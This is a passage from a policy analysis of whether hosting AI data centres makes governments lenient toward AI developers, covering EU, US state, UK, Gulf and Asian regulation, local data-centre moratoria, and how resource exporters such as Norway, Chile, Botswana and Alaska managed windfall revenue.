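The Board could correct Ireland's draft decisions because its other members had different incentives. A regulator in Hamburg or Oslo gains nothing from Irish corporation tax, while its residents bear the harm. The GDPR also required Ireland to show those regulators its drafts, so they could spot a lenient decision before it was final. A company couldn't escape a tougher decision by moving its headquarters out of Dublin, because the same rules apply to any company that serves Europeans.

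This worked less well against delay, because the other authorities can't object until the DPC has written a draft. The GDPR has an emergency procedure for such cases, and Norway, which follows the GDPR without belonging to the EU, used it in July 2023. Meta was still targeting advertisements without users' consent six months after the decisions against Facebook and Instagram. The Norwegian authority banned the practice in Norway for three months and then asked the Board to extend the ban. In October the Board ordered the DPC to impose it throughout the area where the GDPR applies. The EU has since adopted deadlines for cross-border investigations, which start to apply in 2027. The limit is generally 15 months and can be extended for complex cases.

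The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, rather than national regulators, sole authority over providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. National authorities keep most of the supervision of particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants.

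If an American developer puts its European headquarters in Dublin, Ireland can tax its profits, but the European Commission decides whether its models are safe enough. This separates the revenue from the power to regulate, as with Norwegian hydropower. The Commission doesn't depend on corporation tax from a few companies, because the EU's budget comes mainly from member states' contributions and customs duties.

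The Commission has other reasons to be lenient. Member governments want investment, and the United States has threatened tariffs over European technology rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening parts of both the GDPR and the AI Act. According to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* (2026), the Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor supported simpler rules but had significant concerns that the changes would narrow the law's protection. The Commission is also a single regulator, so no vote of 27 authorities can overrule it if it is too lenient with a model provider.

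### When Ireland refused data centres

Ireland has been much stricter about data centres than about how companies handle data. Data centres used 5 percent of the country's electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024. In late 2021 the energy regulator told the grid companies to consider a new data centre's location and whether it could generate its own power before connecting it. The Fiscal Advisory Council describes the result as an effective moratorium on new data centres around Dublin, which lasted until late 2025.

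Councillors in South Dublin went further and voted in 2022 to ban new data centres, but a government minister ordered them to drop the ban. The council still refused Google permission for a new data centre in 2024, partly because the grid had too little spare capacity. The policy that replaced the moratorium requires new data centres to provide enough generation or storage to match their demand, and to cover 80 percent of their yearly use with new renewable electricity from Ireland.

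Ireland's corporation tax receipts roughly doubled between 2021 and 2025, during the freeze. Refusing a data centre cost the treasury little because the firms would record their profits in Ireland anyway. Loudoun County would lose more revenue by refusing one, because it taxes the servers themselves. The electricity shortage also threatened Irish households with blackouts and higher bills, which gave politicians a reason to act.

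The freeze was also only partial. Refusing a grid connection stops a new data centre, but an operator that already has a connection can replace its old servers with AI chips without applying for another, as long as it stays within its existing power limit. Investment in machinery and equipment rose strongly in 2025, and much of it seems to have gone into new equipment for existing data centres.

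## How today's compute hosts have acted on AI rules

Ireland's regulators have dealt with privacy and electricity, but not with whether an AI model is dangerous. Few governments have decided much about that question yet. The table compares ten governments that host frontier compute, want to host it, or regulate the companies that use it.

| Government | Frontier compute hosted | Fiscal dependence on hosting | Binding safety duties on frontier developers | Public body able to test models |
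|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | About 72% of the world's AI compute | Low | None in statute | Yes, if developers agree |
| Virginia | Large | Low for the state, 40% of the general fund in Loudoun County | None | None |
| Texas | Large | Low for the state, probably high in some counties | None, though some harmful uses are illegal | None |
| California | Small for its economy | Low, but AI companies' staff pay a lot of tax | Yes | None |
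| European Union | Under 5% | Low | Yes | Yes, with legal powers |
| United Kingdom | Small | Low | None | Yes, if developers agree |
| UAE | Small, with 1 gigawatt under construction | Unknown | None known | None known |
| Saudi Arabia | Small, with over 6 gigawatts planned | Low so far | None known | None known |
| Malaysia | Small but growing | Low | None known | None known |
| India | Small | Low | None | An institute without legal powers |

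The compute column is the least precise. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, puts the combined share of all countries outside the United States, China and the EU at about 5 percent of the world total. Epoch AI's estimates put the share of everywhere outside the United States and China at about 18 percent. Neither figure separates the smaller hosts, and nobody publishes shares for American states. Adding up known sites wouldn't give reliable shares either, because Epoch AI's list of them covered only 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026. "Large" and "small" are therefore judgements based on what companies have built or announced.

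Fiscal dependence is based on public accounts for Virginia and, for other places, on a judgement of how large hosting revenue could be relative to the budget. The column on duties covers only laws that make developers assess, disclose or reduce the severe dangers of their most capable models, so it leaves out laws on privacy, deepfakes and discrimination. The last column includes public bodies whose staff test advanced models, whether or not a law gives them access. "None known" is less certain than "none", because draft rules in the Gulf and Malaysia change quickly.

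The two governments with binding duties host little frontier compute for their size, while Virginia, Texas and the Gulf states have no such duties. A resource curse could produce this pattern, but so could chance or other differences between these governments, and ten cases are too few to separate the explanations. If one government in ten imposed safety duties, regardless of how much compute it hosted, five hosts picked at random would all lack them 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). Other differences also coincide with hosting. California is home to most of the leading developers, the EU has a very large market, and Virginia and Texas both had Republican governors when their main AI bills passed.

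### California and the companies based there

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act became law in September 2025, and Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* lists it among the state's new laws on developers. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

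None of these conditions depends on where the chips are. A San Francisco company that trains its model in Abilene has the same duties as one that trains in San José. California can enforce these duties because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters and thousands of employees there, and moving those employees would be harder than moving a training run.

California also depends on these companies for revenue, because it collects income tax on their employees' pay and share gains. It regulated them anyway, which counts against the simple theory that fiscal dependence prevents regulation. But the law is milder than a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required safeguards against catastrophic harm before training began. It would also have made operators of large computing clusters identify any customer renting enough compute to train a covered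 model, which is the kind of duty a host would need to impose. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models regardless of how people used them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had warned the sponsor that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

Texas, a much larger host of frontier compute, passed an AI law, HB 149, in June 2025. Among other things, it bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, and the attorney general enforces it. But it doesn't require developers to test models for dangerous abilities. An early draft put much broader duties on companies whose AI makes important decisions about people, but the sponsor dropped most of them after businesses objected.

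In the same month, another Texas law, SB 6, gave the state power over the data centres themselves. New sites that draw 75 megawatts or more must be able to cut their demand when the grid operator orders it in an emergency. Texas can therefore switch off a large AI cluster to prevent a blackout, but it has no similar procedure for stopping a dangerous model.

### Testing models without hosting them

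The United Kingdom has the opposite combination of strengths. Its government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 and hired researchers from leading AI companies. In December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). The models don't have to run in Britain, because staff can test them by sending tasks over the internet.

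Hosting, then, isn't necessary for getting information or skilled staff, two of the things a regulator needs. The institute needs some compute for its own research, but far less than a company needs to train a frontier model. Britain had other advantages that many countries lack. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the country is partly a home state, and its universities produce many of the researchers the institute wants to hire.

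The institute can't force a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Developers cooperate voluntarily, so one that expected a bad result could refuse. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes British AI policy as relying on existing regulators for each industry, none of which was set up to supervise frontier models. The EU has the legal powers that Britain lacks, but hosts little more of the world's compute than Britain does.

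The US government, whose territory holds most of the world's AI compute, also tests models by agreement, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It went further in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs, and companies with very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. This was close to the register of compute that Sastry, Heim and their co-authors discussed. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and, as Prabhakar and colleagues recount, replaced it with a policy of American leadership and fewer barriers to AI development. The change followed an election, and federal revenue from data centres was too small to explain it.

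### Virginia's vetoed AI bill

Virginia came close to regulating AI in 2025. Its legislature passed a bill on "high-risk" systems, which make or strongly influence important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. The bill would have put duties on developers and on businesses using these systems, and the attorney general would have enforced it with civil penalties. Its sponsor, Michelle Maldonado, called it a bill on "algorithmic fairness", according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). The bill would not have required anyone to test whether a frontier model could help build a weapon.

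Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in March. In his veto message (Governor of Virginia, *Governor's Veto*, 2025), he argued that it would cost jobs, discourage "the attraction of new business investment", and burden startups without large legal departments the most. He also thought that existing privacy and discrimination laws already covered much of what the bill addressed. The message doesn't mention data centres. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, had made similar points about small firms and existing law when it asked him for the veto a month earlier.

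The link between the veto and hosting comes from a law firm, Reed Smith, in *Veto means no new AI regulation for the data center capital*. Youngkin may have been thinking of data centres when he mentioned investment, but a company that only rents out computing power would have had little to fear from a bill on hiring software. Amazon and Microsoft had more reason to care because they also develop AI, but they would have had the same objections in a state with no data centres.

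Another of Youngkin's vetoes that spring is better evidence of leniency towards the industry. A bill by Josh Thomas, a delegate from Prince William County, would have required a study of noise near homes and schools before a local government approved a large data centre. Youngkin called it a "one-size-fits-all approach" and said communities should decide for themselves, according to WTOP's *Virginia data center reform bill vetoed by Gov. Youngkin* (2025). The veto left the decision to the counties, which have the most data centre revenue to lose.

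Virginia's next governor, the Democrat Abigail Spanberger, took office in January 2026, and most of that year's AI bills stalled too, including measures on chatbots that talk to minors and on insurers' use of AI. This time federal money was a factor. In December 2025 Trump had threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws, which could cost Virginia more than $800 million, according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026). That is about four times what Virginia's tax department expects the state treasury to receive each year from the data centre projects covered by one year's sales tax exemptions.

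A spokesperson for Spanberger told WHRO (2026), a public broadcaster, that her office wanted AI legislation to respond to workers' needs, fit her goal of making Virginia the top state for business, and take account of the risk to federal funding. Hosting compute may have been part of the business goal, but the risk to federal funding is the more specific explanation.

One of the bills that passed could eventually help Virginia regulate models. It requires a legislative commission to study independent organisations that would assess AI models to prevent injuries and property damage, according to Williams Mullen's *General Assembly Hot Topic Bills* (2026). The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026. The study imposes no duties on developers, but outside testers could supply the technical staff the state lacks.

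### The Gulf states, Malaysia and India

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is known to have a law that requires developers to test frontier models. The UAE has a data protection law and a voluntary charter of AI principles for companies. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a district with its own civil law, has binding rules on AI that processes personal data, and its data protection commissioner enforces them.

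Abu Dhabi, where the 5-gigawatt campus is being built, makes AI policy through its Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, created in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, chairs the council, and G42's chief executive has been a member. A safety rule that was expensive for G42 would probably have to get past both of them.

Saudi Arabia's main AI agency is the Saudi Data and AI Authority. It enforces the data protection law and publishes voluntary principles on AI ethics. It also promotes the AI industry and developed ALLaM, an Arabic language model that the state-backed company Humain now offers. Its staff therefore probably know enough to test models, but they would be judging an industry they are supposed to help grow.

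Both states had concentrated power in their ruling families long before they bought AI chips, so this lack of independence isn't evidence that compute caused a curse. Compute could still make independent regulation less likely by giving the people in charge a larger stake in the industry. The strict conditions on the Gulf's chips come from the United States and concern security, not dangerous models.

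Malaysia's main problem is a lack of information about its chip exports. Epoch AI found that China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with smuggling of about $3 billion of AI chips. Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large suggests that Malaysian officials did not keep good track of where advanced chips were going. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips. Its guidelines on AI ethics were voluntary, and its government had begun work on an AI bill.

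India has an AI Safety Institute that works through universities and other partners. The government's guidelines rely mainly on voluntary measures and existing law. India plans to give foreign operators a tax holiday but isn't asking for access to their models in return.

### Counties that limit their own revenue

Loudoun County has done nearly the opposite of what rentier theory predicts. It gets 40 percent of its general fund from data centres and has cut its residents' tax rate, so by that theory officials should be anxious to protect the industry and residents should be content. The county did treat data centres generously for about 25 years, allowing them wherever it allowed offices. On 18 March 2025 its supervisors ended this automatic approval. Each new project now needs a special exception, which the board can refuse after public hearings (Schneider and Stolley, 2025, *Loudoun County,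 Virginia, Eliminates By-Right Data Center Development*).

In November 2026 the board went further and paused new applications for data centres and electrical substations for 12 months from 15 September. Supervisors voted seven to one for the pause, with one abstention, according to the Russian technology news site ServerNews (2026). Cornfield (2026), in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, linked the vote to a growing backlash against development in northern Virginia. A month earlier, Amazon had dropped a project on a former university campus in Ashburn that residents and elected officials had fought (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*).

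The pause also shows that legal power can depend on how willing a government is to use it. Loudoun County had earlier told residents on its website that its board had no authority to impose a moratorium, because Virginia law required it to judge each application on its merits. Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which local governments have only the powers the state gives them. Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026) explains that counties in neighbouring Maryland have more freedom. One of them, Prince George's County, adopted a two-year moratorium in July. An industry group has warned Loudoun that its reversal could lead to lawsuits.

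Juli Briskman, a Loudoun supervisor who wanted the pause, said residents had "basically been begging us to do something", according to News From The States' *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). The county is using the time to finish new rules on noise, building heights, on-site power generation and substation locations. The rules are expected in 2027, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds*. Prince William County, which also relies heavily on data centre revenue, voted unanimously in September to end automatic approvals of data centres (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*).

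The theory fails here partly because it assumes that citizens complain only about how the state treats them. An oil state's wells are often in the desert or out at sea, but Loudoun's data centres are next to houses. Residents hear the fans, see the power lines and blame the industry for their electricity bills. One more data centre brings each household a small tax benefit, while the people living beside it bear most of the nuisance. Those people also vote for the county supervisors, whereas few subjects of an oil monarchy can vote for the people who govern them.

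Vernon's obsolescing bargain explains more. Loudoun has about 245 data centres operating or under construction, and their owners can't move the buildings. The pause leaves them in place, so they will keep paying tax. It may even help their owners, since a permitted site with power becomes more valuable when the county stops approving others. Loudoun has therefore risked some future growth but little current revenue, much as Ireland did when it froze new grid connections. A rule that made existing operators turn customers away would be a harder test, because it would put current revenue at risk.

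Voters elsewhere have been as hostile. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local data-centre measures in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Many of these places had no large data centre yet, so voters were rejecting a windfall before their communities relied on it. Memphis, where Colossus 2 stands, has been more hesitant than Loudoun. Its leaders rejected an 18-month moratorium and restricted new projects for 135 days instead, ServerNews reports.

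These fights are about electricity bills, water, noise, air pollution and land, and S&P Global (2026) lists much the same concerns in its account of the local moratoria. People who object to a data centre's noise don't necessarily care what models run inside, and a town that blocks construction learns nothing about a model's dangers. Counties also couldn't easily use their new powers for AI safety. Conditions on a planning permit generally have to concern the use of the land, so a court would probably reject one that required testing models for dangerous abilities.

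The votes weaken one argument for a resource curse by showing that elected officials will defy an important taxpayer when enough voters ask them to. It is unclear whether voters would also ask for safety tests.

### A tax promise that Virginia wouldn't break

In 2026, Virginia's state government was divided over the sales tax exemption it has promised data centres until 2035. Senator Louise Lucas, who chairs the Senate's finance committee, wanted to end the exemption early, but the House of Delegates and Governor Spanberger refused. They argued that ending it would break a promise and hurt the state's image with business, according to The Franklin News-Post. Legislators and technology lobbyists negotiated until the last moments of the regular session, which ended in March without a budget, according to WHRO's *Negotiators reveal $207B Virginia budget compromise* (2026).

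In June the two chambers kept the exemption and settled on the two-year electricity tax, which charges data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026) called the tax unprecedented. It should raise more than the $977 million in Lucas's original proposal. The promise thus worked like a narrow stabilisation clause, protecting operators from losing one tax break but not from a new tax.

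A 100-megawatt data centre running continuously would pay about $9.6 million a year, or $19 million over two years. That's about 0.2 percent of the $10 billion that Phillips-Robins and his co-authors estimate such a site is worth, so few operators would leave because of it. Operators could just as easily afford a safety rule that cost the same, though it would bring the state no revenue.

Spanberger's defence of the exemption suggests how local revenue can influence a state. When a reporter asked whether the exemption might become too expensive, she pointed to the "billions upon billions of dollars that flow to local communities". The state gets back only about half of what it gives up in tax, so a governor who thought only of the state budget might have ended the exemption. Counties' income from data centres had become a reason for the state, which could also regulate AI models, to keep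 it. But she was discussing tax, and there is no sign that she used the same argument against an AI safety bill.

### Secrecy agreements and hurried approvals

Competition for data centres has weakened some local governments before construction began. *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* (Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally, 2026) describes how companies choose sites in secret and places bid against each other for fear of missing out. Officials then make "hasty sprints" through complicated negotiations over power, permits and tax breaks. Most take the first offer or change only its details. Later, residents can seldom see how much tax a data centre pays or how the government spends it.

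Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or planned data centres had signed secrecy agreements. Companies have an ordinary reason to ask for them, since land prices rise when owners learn that Amazon or Google is the buyer. But an official who has signed one may be unable to consult an outside engineer or ask a neighbouring county what it was offered, and voters may not learn who the company is until after the main decisions are made.

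A confidentiality agreement can do lasting harm if it covers a site's operations, whereas one that hides only the buyer's name stops mattering once the project is public. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper, and therefore the city's own residents, from learning how much water Google's data centres used. Google paid the city's legal costs. The city gave up a year later, and the records showed that the data centres took more than a quarter of its water. A similar agreement about chips and customers would stop a host government from publishing the information that AI safety depends on, and perhaps from sharing it with another regulator.

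Uruguay's environment ministry also withheld figures on how much water a planned Google data centre would need, and a researcher had to go to court to get them. The figures were released in 2023, during a severe drought, and showed that the centre would need 7.6 million litres a day. Google later changed the design to use air cooling. In both countries, disclosure led to a better project, but only after a newspaper or a private citizen had forced the government to release the information.

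The clearest case of a regulator interpreting a rule in an operator's favour is in Memphis. In 2024, xAI began running gas turbines without air pollution permits at its first Colossus data centre there. The county health department treated the turbines as temporary equipment that didn't need permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted more than 30 turbines in the spring of 2025. The department granted a permit for 15 that July, about a year after the site opened. Its officials may have believed that the law allowed xAI to run the turbines without permits, but their decision gave the company the speed it wanted most. An AI regulator under the same pressure might let a training run begin before finishing its checks.

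Goetzel and colleagues think local governments now have more bargaining power because AI companies are competing for the few large sites with good power connections. They recommend asking for benefits such as computing time for local universities, research partnerships and job training. Of these, computing time could do the most for safety, since academics need it to study advanced models and governments could hire people trained on those models. Hosts could also ask for records of large training runs, but they rarely do.

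### Lighter AI rules as an attraction

Argentina has come closest to advertising weak AI regulation. In 2024 Demian Reidel, then President Javier Milei's chief economic adviser, told the Financial Times that Argentina could offer AI companies an alternative to Europe and California, where he thought regulation had gone too far. In October 2025 OpenAI and an Argentine energy company, Sur Energy, announced a letter of intent for a data centre project there worth up to $25 billion. A letter of intent does not commit anyone to build. Cheap land, wind power and the country's thirty-year guarantee of stable taxes may also have mattered more to the companies than AI policy.

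Strict rules in some host countries could make lenient ones more attractive to technology companies. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, suggests that opposition in the United States may lead companies to look to Latin America for "a more pliant environment". Americas Quarterly's *Latin America’s Data Center Gold Rush* (2026) advises the region's governments to set clear rules to get the best terms. If companies do move in search of leniency, it will be even harder to tell whether hosting data centres weakened a country's rules or companies chose the country because its rules were already weak.

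Governments that host little compute relax their rules too. The EU revised the timetable for several of its AI Act duties in 2026, as Prabhakar and colleagues note, though these duties concern high-risk uses, not frontier models. Hosting revenue can't be the reason, because the EU has hardly any. European officials want more AI investment of every kind, and many fear their companies are falling behind.

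No operator is publicly known to have made a particular data centre conditional on weaker AI safety rules. Youngkin wrote about business investment in general, Kwon warned about losing engineers, and Reidel offered something that no company had openly demanded. Companies might not need to make an explicit demand where a host has no safety rules to weaken. A secrecy agreement could also hide a demand, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that companies don't make them in private.

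## How resource exporters handled the money

A host that could lose its data centre revenue without closing schools would have less to fear from an operator's threat to leave. Several resource exporters have tried to reach that position by saving part of their revenue and limiting how much they spend each year. Some kept to these limits for decades, while others abandoned them once money ran short.

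### Norway: spending the return, not the revenue

Norway found oil in 1969, when it was already an established democracy with a professional civil service. Oil companies there pay the ordinary company tax of 22 percent and then a special tax of 71.8 percent on the remaining profit, or 78 percent in all.

Companies keep investing at that tax rate partly because they can deduct the full cost of an investment immediately when calculating the special tax, as Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system* explains. The state in effect pays a large share of the cost of a new platform and later takes the same share of the income, so the special tax shouldn't make a profitable project unprofitable.

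The Norwegian state also owns stakes in many oil and gas fields and 67 percent of the oil company Equinor. According to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues*, these holdings should bring in about 219 billion kroner of the 521 billion (roughly $50 billion) that the state expects from petroleum in 2026. So even with a 78 percent tax, about two fifths of the money comes from ownership. A country that hosts AI compute but owns none of the chips would have trouble matching that income.

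Norway's government puts all of its net petroleum revenue into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad, partly to limit Dutch disease. Each year, parliament transfers enough from the fund to cover the deficit in the rest of the budget. Under a guideline adopted in 2001, these withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected return after inflation, so that the fund keeps its real value. The government estimated that return at 4 percent in 2001 and lowered the estimate to 3 percent from 2018.

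Norway's fiscal guideline separates spending from the year's oil income. The government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* forecast that petroleum cash flow would fall from 664 billion kroner to 521 billion, while planned spending from the oil fund rose from 534 billion to 579 billion. For 2027, the government has proposed spending 608.4 billion, or 2.7 percent of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026).

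Norway now depends on the fund itself. The IMF found that the fund was worth about 490 percent of the mainland economy's yearly output in 2024. It was to pay for 26.8 percent of the 2026 budget, up from 21.5 percent in 2024. The finance ministry warns that this reliance makes the budget more vulnerable to a sharp and lasting fall in share prices.

Suppose the fund lost 30 percent of the 20,500 billion kroner that the ministry expected it to hold at the start of 2026. Three percent of the remainder would be about 430 billion, which is 149 billion less than planned spending, a gap of about 7 percent of the budget. The guideline lets the government close such a gap over several years, and the ministry aims to spend slightly less than 3 percent in normal years so it can spend more in bad ones.

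Norway's 3 percent guideline is not legally binding. Parliament can vote to withdraw more, and did so during the pandemic before returning to it. The Progress Party campaigned against the guideline for years but kept to it in government from 2013 to 2020. Norway's success therefore depends on broad political agreement, which is harder for other countries to copy than a spending rule.

A compute host would also need to invest differently. At the end of 2024, the Norwegian fund's three largest shareholdings were Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. These shares diversify an oil exporter's wealth, but if a compute host owned them, a slump in AI would reduce both its tax revenue and its savings. Norway had a similar problem with oil shares, and in 2019 it decided to sell the fund's holdings in companies that only explore for and produce oil.

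### Chile: budgeting for an ordinary copper price

Since 2001, Chile's government has set a target for its structural balance, the budget balance it would have if copper sold at its long-run price and output were at its normal level. Each year the finance ministry asks a panel of independent experts to forecast the copper price over the next ten years, and a similar panel helps estimate normal output. The budget office, Dipres, treats the gap between the market price and the panel's forecast as temporary.

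Suppose the panel sets the long-run price at $4 a pound, the market price is $5, and each extra cent brings the state $20 million. The government collects $2 billion more than it would at the long-run price, but it can't count this towards its target, so it has to save the money. If the market price drops to $3, it can withdraw or borrow $2 billion and leave spending unchanged.

The panels matter because politicians tend to believe booms will last. In *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality*, the economist Jeffrey Frankel found that official forecasts are usually too optimistic, especially in booms. The bias can be worse in countries with formal budget rules, perhaps because an optimistic forecast is the easiest way to appear to comply. Frankel thought Chile's main innovation was having independent experts make the estimates, more than the budget rule itself.

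Chile's system for saving copper revenue worked well in the boom of the 2000s. The government saved despite loud demands to spend, and its stabilisation fund held about $20 billion at the end of 2008. In 2009 the government withdrew nearly half of that to fight the recession.

It has worked much less well since 2022. Torres (2026), an economist at Chile's Universidad San Sebastián, compares the targets with the results in a table.

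| Year | Target for the structural balance (% of GDP) | Result (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −3.9 | +0.5 |
| 2023 | −2.1 | −2.7 |
| 2024 | −1.9 | −3.3 |
| 2025 | −1.1, later changed to −1.6 | −3.7 |

The experts set the copper price used in the calculation, but the government forecasts most other revenue itself, and Torres points to a recent history of systematic overestimates. Chile has had an Autonomous Fiscal Council since 2019, but it can only advise. The council has repeatedly warned about these forecasts, and in its June 2026 half-yearly report it described a "persistent deterioration" of the structural balance (Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, 2026).

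The government also sets the target by decree and can change it the same way. In 2022 it planned a structural deficit of 0.3 percent of GDP for 2026, but later decrees raised that to 0.5 and then 1.1 percent (CEF Análisis, 2026). President José Antonio Kast, who took office in March 2026, had promised to balance the structural budget by 2030 (RANE, *Chile government abandons Kast's goal of balancing budget by 2030*, 2026). His decree instead allows a deficit of 2.6 percent, falling to 1.5 percent by 2030 (Chile's Ministry of Finance, *Ministry of Finance sets public finance trajectory with sustained structural deficit reduction*). Libertad y Desarrollo (2026), a free-market think tank, argues that no institution can secure the targets unless the finance ministry is committed to them. The missed targets support that view, although the earlier record suggests that the panels made commitment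 easier.

### Botswana: diamonds for investment

Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966, a year before prospectors found its first large diamond mine. Its government owns half of Debswana, the main mining company, and De Beers owns the other half. The government decided that diamonds should pay for investment and ordinary taxes for running costs. It checked this with a simple ratio:

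sustainable budget index = running costs, excluding education and health ÷ revenue from sources other than minerals

Botswana tracks an index that divides the government's day-to-day spending by its non-mineral revenue. A figure below 1 means that the state isn't using mineral money for day-to-day costs. The index leaves out education and health because the government counts them as investment in people. For about three decades, Botswana was among the fastest-growing economies in the world, and the index was usually below 1. Since 1994, part of the surplus has gone into the Pula Fund, which invests abroad.

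But the government has to pay teachers every year, even if it counts their salaries as investment. The index was also only a guideline, and no law set how much the government had to put into the Pula Fund or could take out. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government ran frequent deficits and drew down its share of the fund, so it had little left when the diamond market collapsed.

Debswana's diamond sales fell by about half in 2024, as demand weakened and buyers turned to laboratory-grown stones, and Botswana's economy shrank by 3 percent. In August 2025, President Duma Boko declared a public health emergency because hospitals were running out of medicine. Minerals had helped to build the health service, but the country could no longer fully supply it. The fall in diamond sales was one cause of the shortage, and inflated prices in the supply system were another.

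Botswana's political institutions held up better than its savings. During the slump, voters removed the party that had governed since independence, and it handed over power peacefully. This fits the view that Botswana had good government first and that good government led to the fiscal rule.

### Alaska: a fund that pays its residents

Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal, and only another statewide vote can change that. In 1982 the state began paying each resident a yearly dividend from the earnings. Jay Hammond, the governor who promoted the plan, wanted people to have a personal reason to defend the fund.

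Alaskans have defended the state's Permanent Fund, and no legislature has spent its principal. The principal and accumulated earnings now total about $80 billion. But Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and relied on oil to pay for services, and when oil prices fell after 2014, the state ran large deficits. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the fund's dividends to residents, which cut the payment to $1,022 per person. The next year, Alaska's supreme court ruled that the legislature has to approve the dividend annually, like any other spending.

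Since 2018 the state has also used the fund's earnings to pay for services. It can withdraw about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year. The constitution protects the savings but doesn't settle who should benefit from them, so legislators divide the withdrawal between dividends and the budget. A dividend of $1,000, as in 2025, costs more than $600 million, and legislators who want to pay more have to cut services, raise taxes or overdraw the earnings. The formula in the dividend law would produce a much larger payment, but the legislature doesn't follow it.

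A data centre dividend could make a host more lenient towards the operator by giving every resident a financial interest in its future. Alaska partly avoids this because its dividend comes from investments around the world, so no single oil company could stop it by leaving. A county that paid residents a share of the current year's server tax would lack that protection. Louisa County's tax cut is closer to such a payment than to Alaska's dividend.

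### How governments broke their own rules

Alberta, Canada's main oil province, created its Heritage Savings Trust Fund the same year Alaska created its own fund. The province at first deposited 30 percent of its resource revenue. It halved that share in the early 1980s, when it also started spending the fund's income, and stopped regular deposits in 1987 after oil prices fell. The fund then held about C$12 billion. Thirty years later it held about C$18 billion, less than the roughly C$23 billion it needed to keep up with inflation. Alaska's fund was worth about US$60 billion by then.

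Alberta's deposits depended on a law that the provincial legislature could change by majority vote, and one party governed from 1971 to 2015. Few residents would have noticed a missed deposit, since the fund paid them nothing directly, but they would have noticed a provincial sales tax, which Alberta, unlike the other provinces, doesn't charge.

Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, did worse. It gained control of its phosphate mines soon after independence in 1968 and put much of the income into trusts, which were worth more than A$1 billion around 1990. The trustees bought hotels and office towers and invested in a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci, which failed. The government covered its deficits by borrowing against the trusts' property. In 2004, when it couldn't repay the loans, receivers took the buildings, including a tower in Melbourne.

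A rule against withdrawals would not have saved Nauru's trusts, because the government could borrow against them instead. Citizens also had little public information about the accounts. The country then came to rely heavily on another kind of hosting, a detention centre for asylum seekers that Australia pays for. In 2015 Nauru set up a new trust with Australia and other donors, who share control over the money.

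Chad had outside supervision from the start. In the late 1990s, oil companies led by Exxon wanted the World Bank to support a pipeline from Chad to the coast of Cameroon, partly as protection against political risk. The bank agreed on condition that Chad pass a law on how to spend the revenue. Of every $100 in royalties and dividends, $10 would go into a foreign account for future generations, $72 to priorities such as health, education and roads, and $4.50 to the oil region. The government could spend only the remaining $13.50 freely. The money passed through an account in London, and a committee that included members of civil society had to approve spending.

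Chad's oil began to flow in 2003. In December 2005, facing rebels and unpaid salaries, Chad's parliament abolished the fund for future generations, added security to the list of priorities and doubled the share that the government could spend freely. The World Bank suspended its loans and had the London account frozen. Chad threatened to shut off the oil, and the two sides compromised in 2006. In 2008 Chad repaid what it owed for the pipeline, and the bank withdrew.

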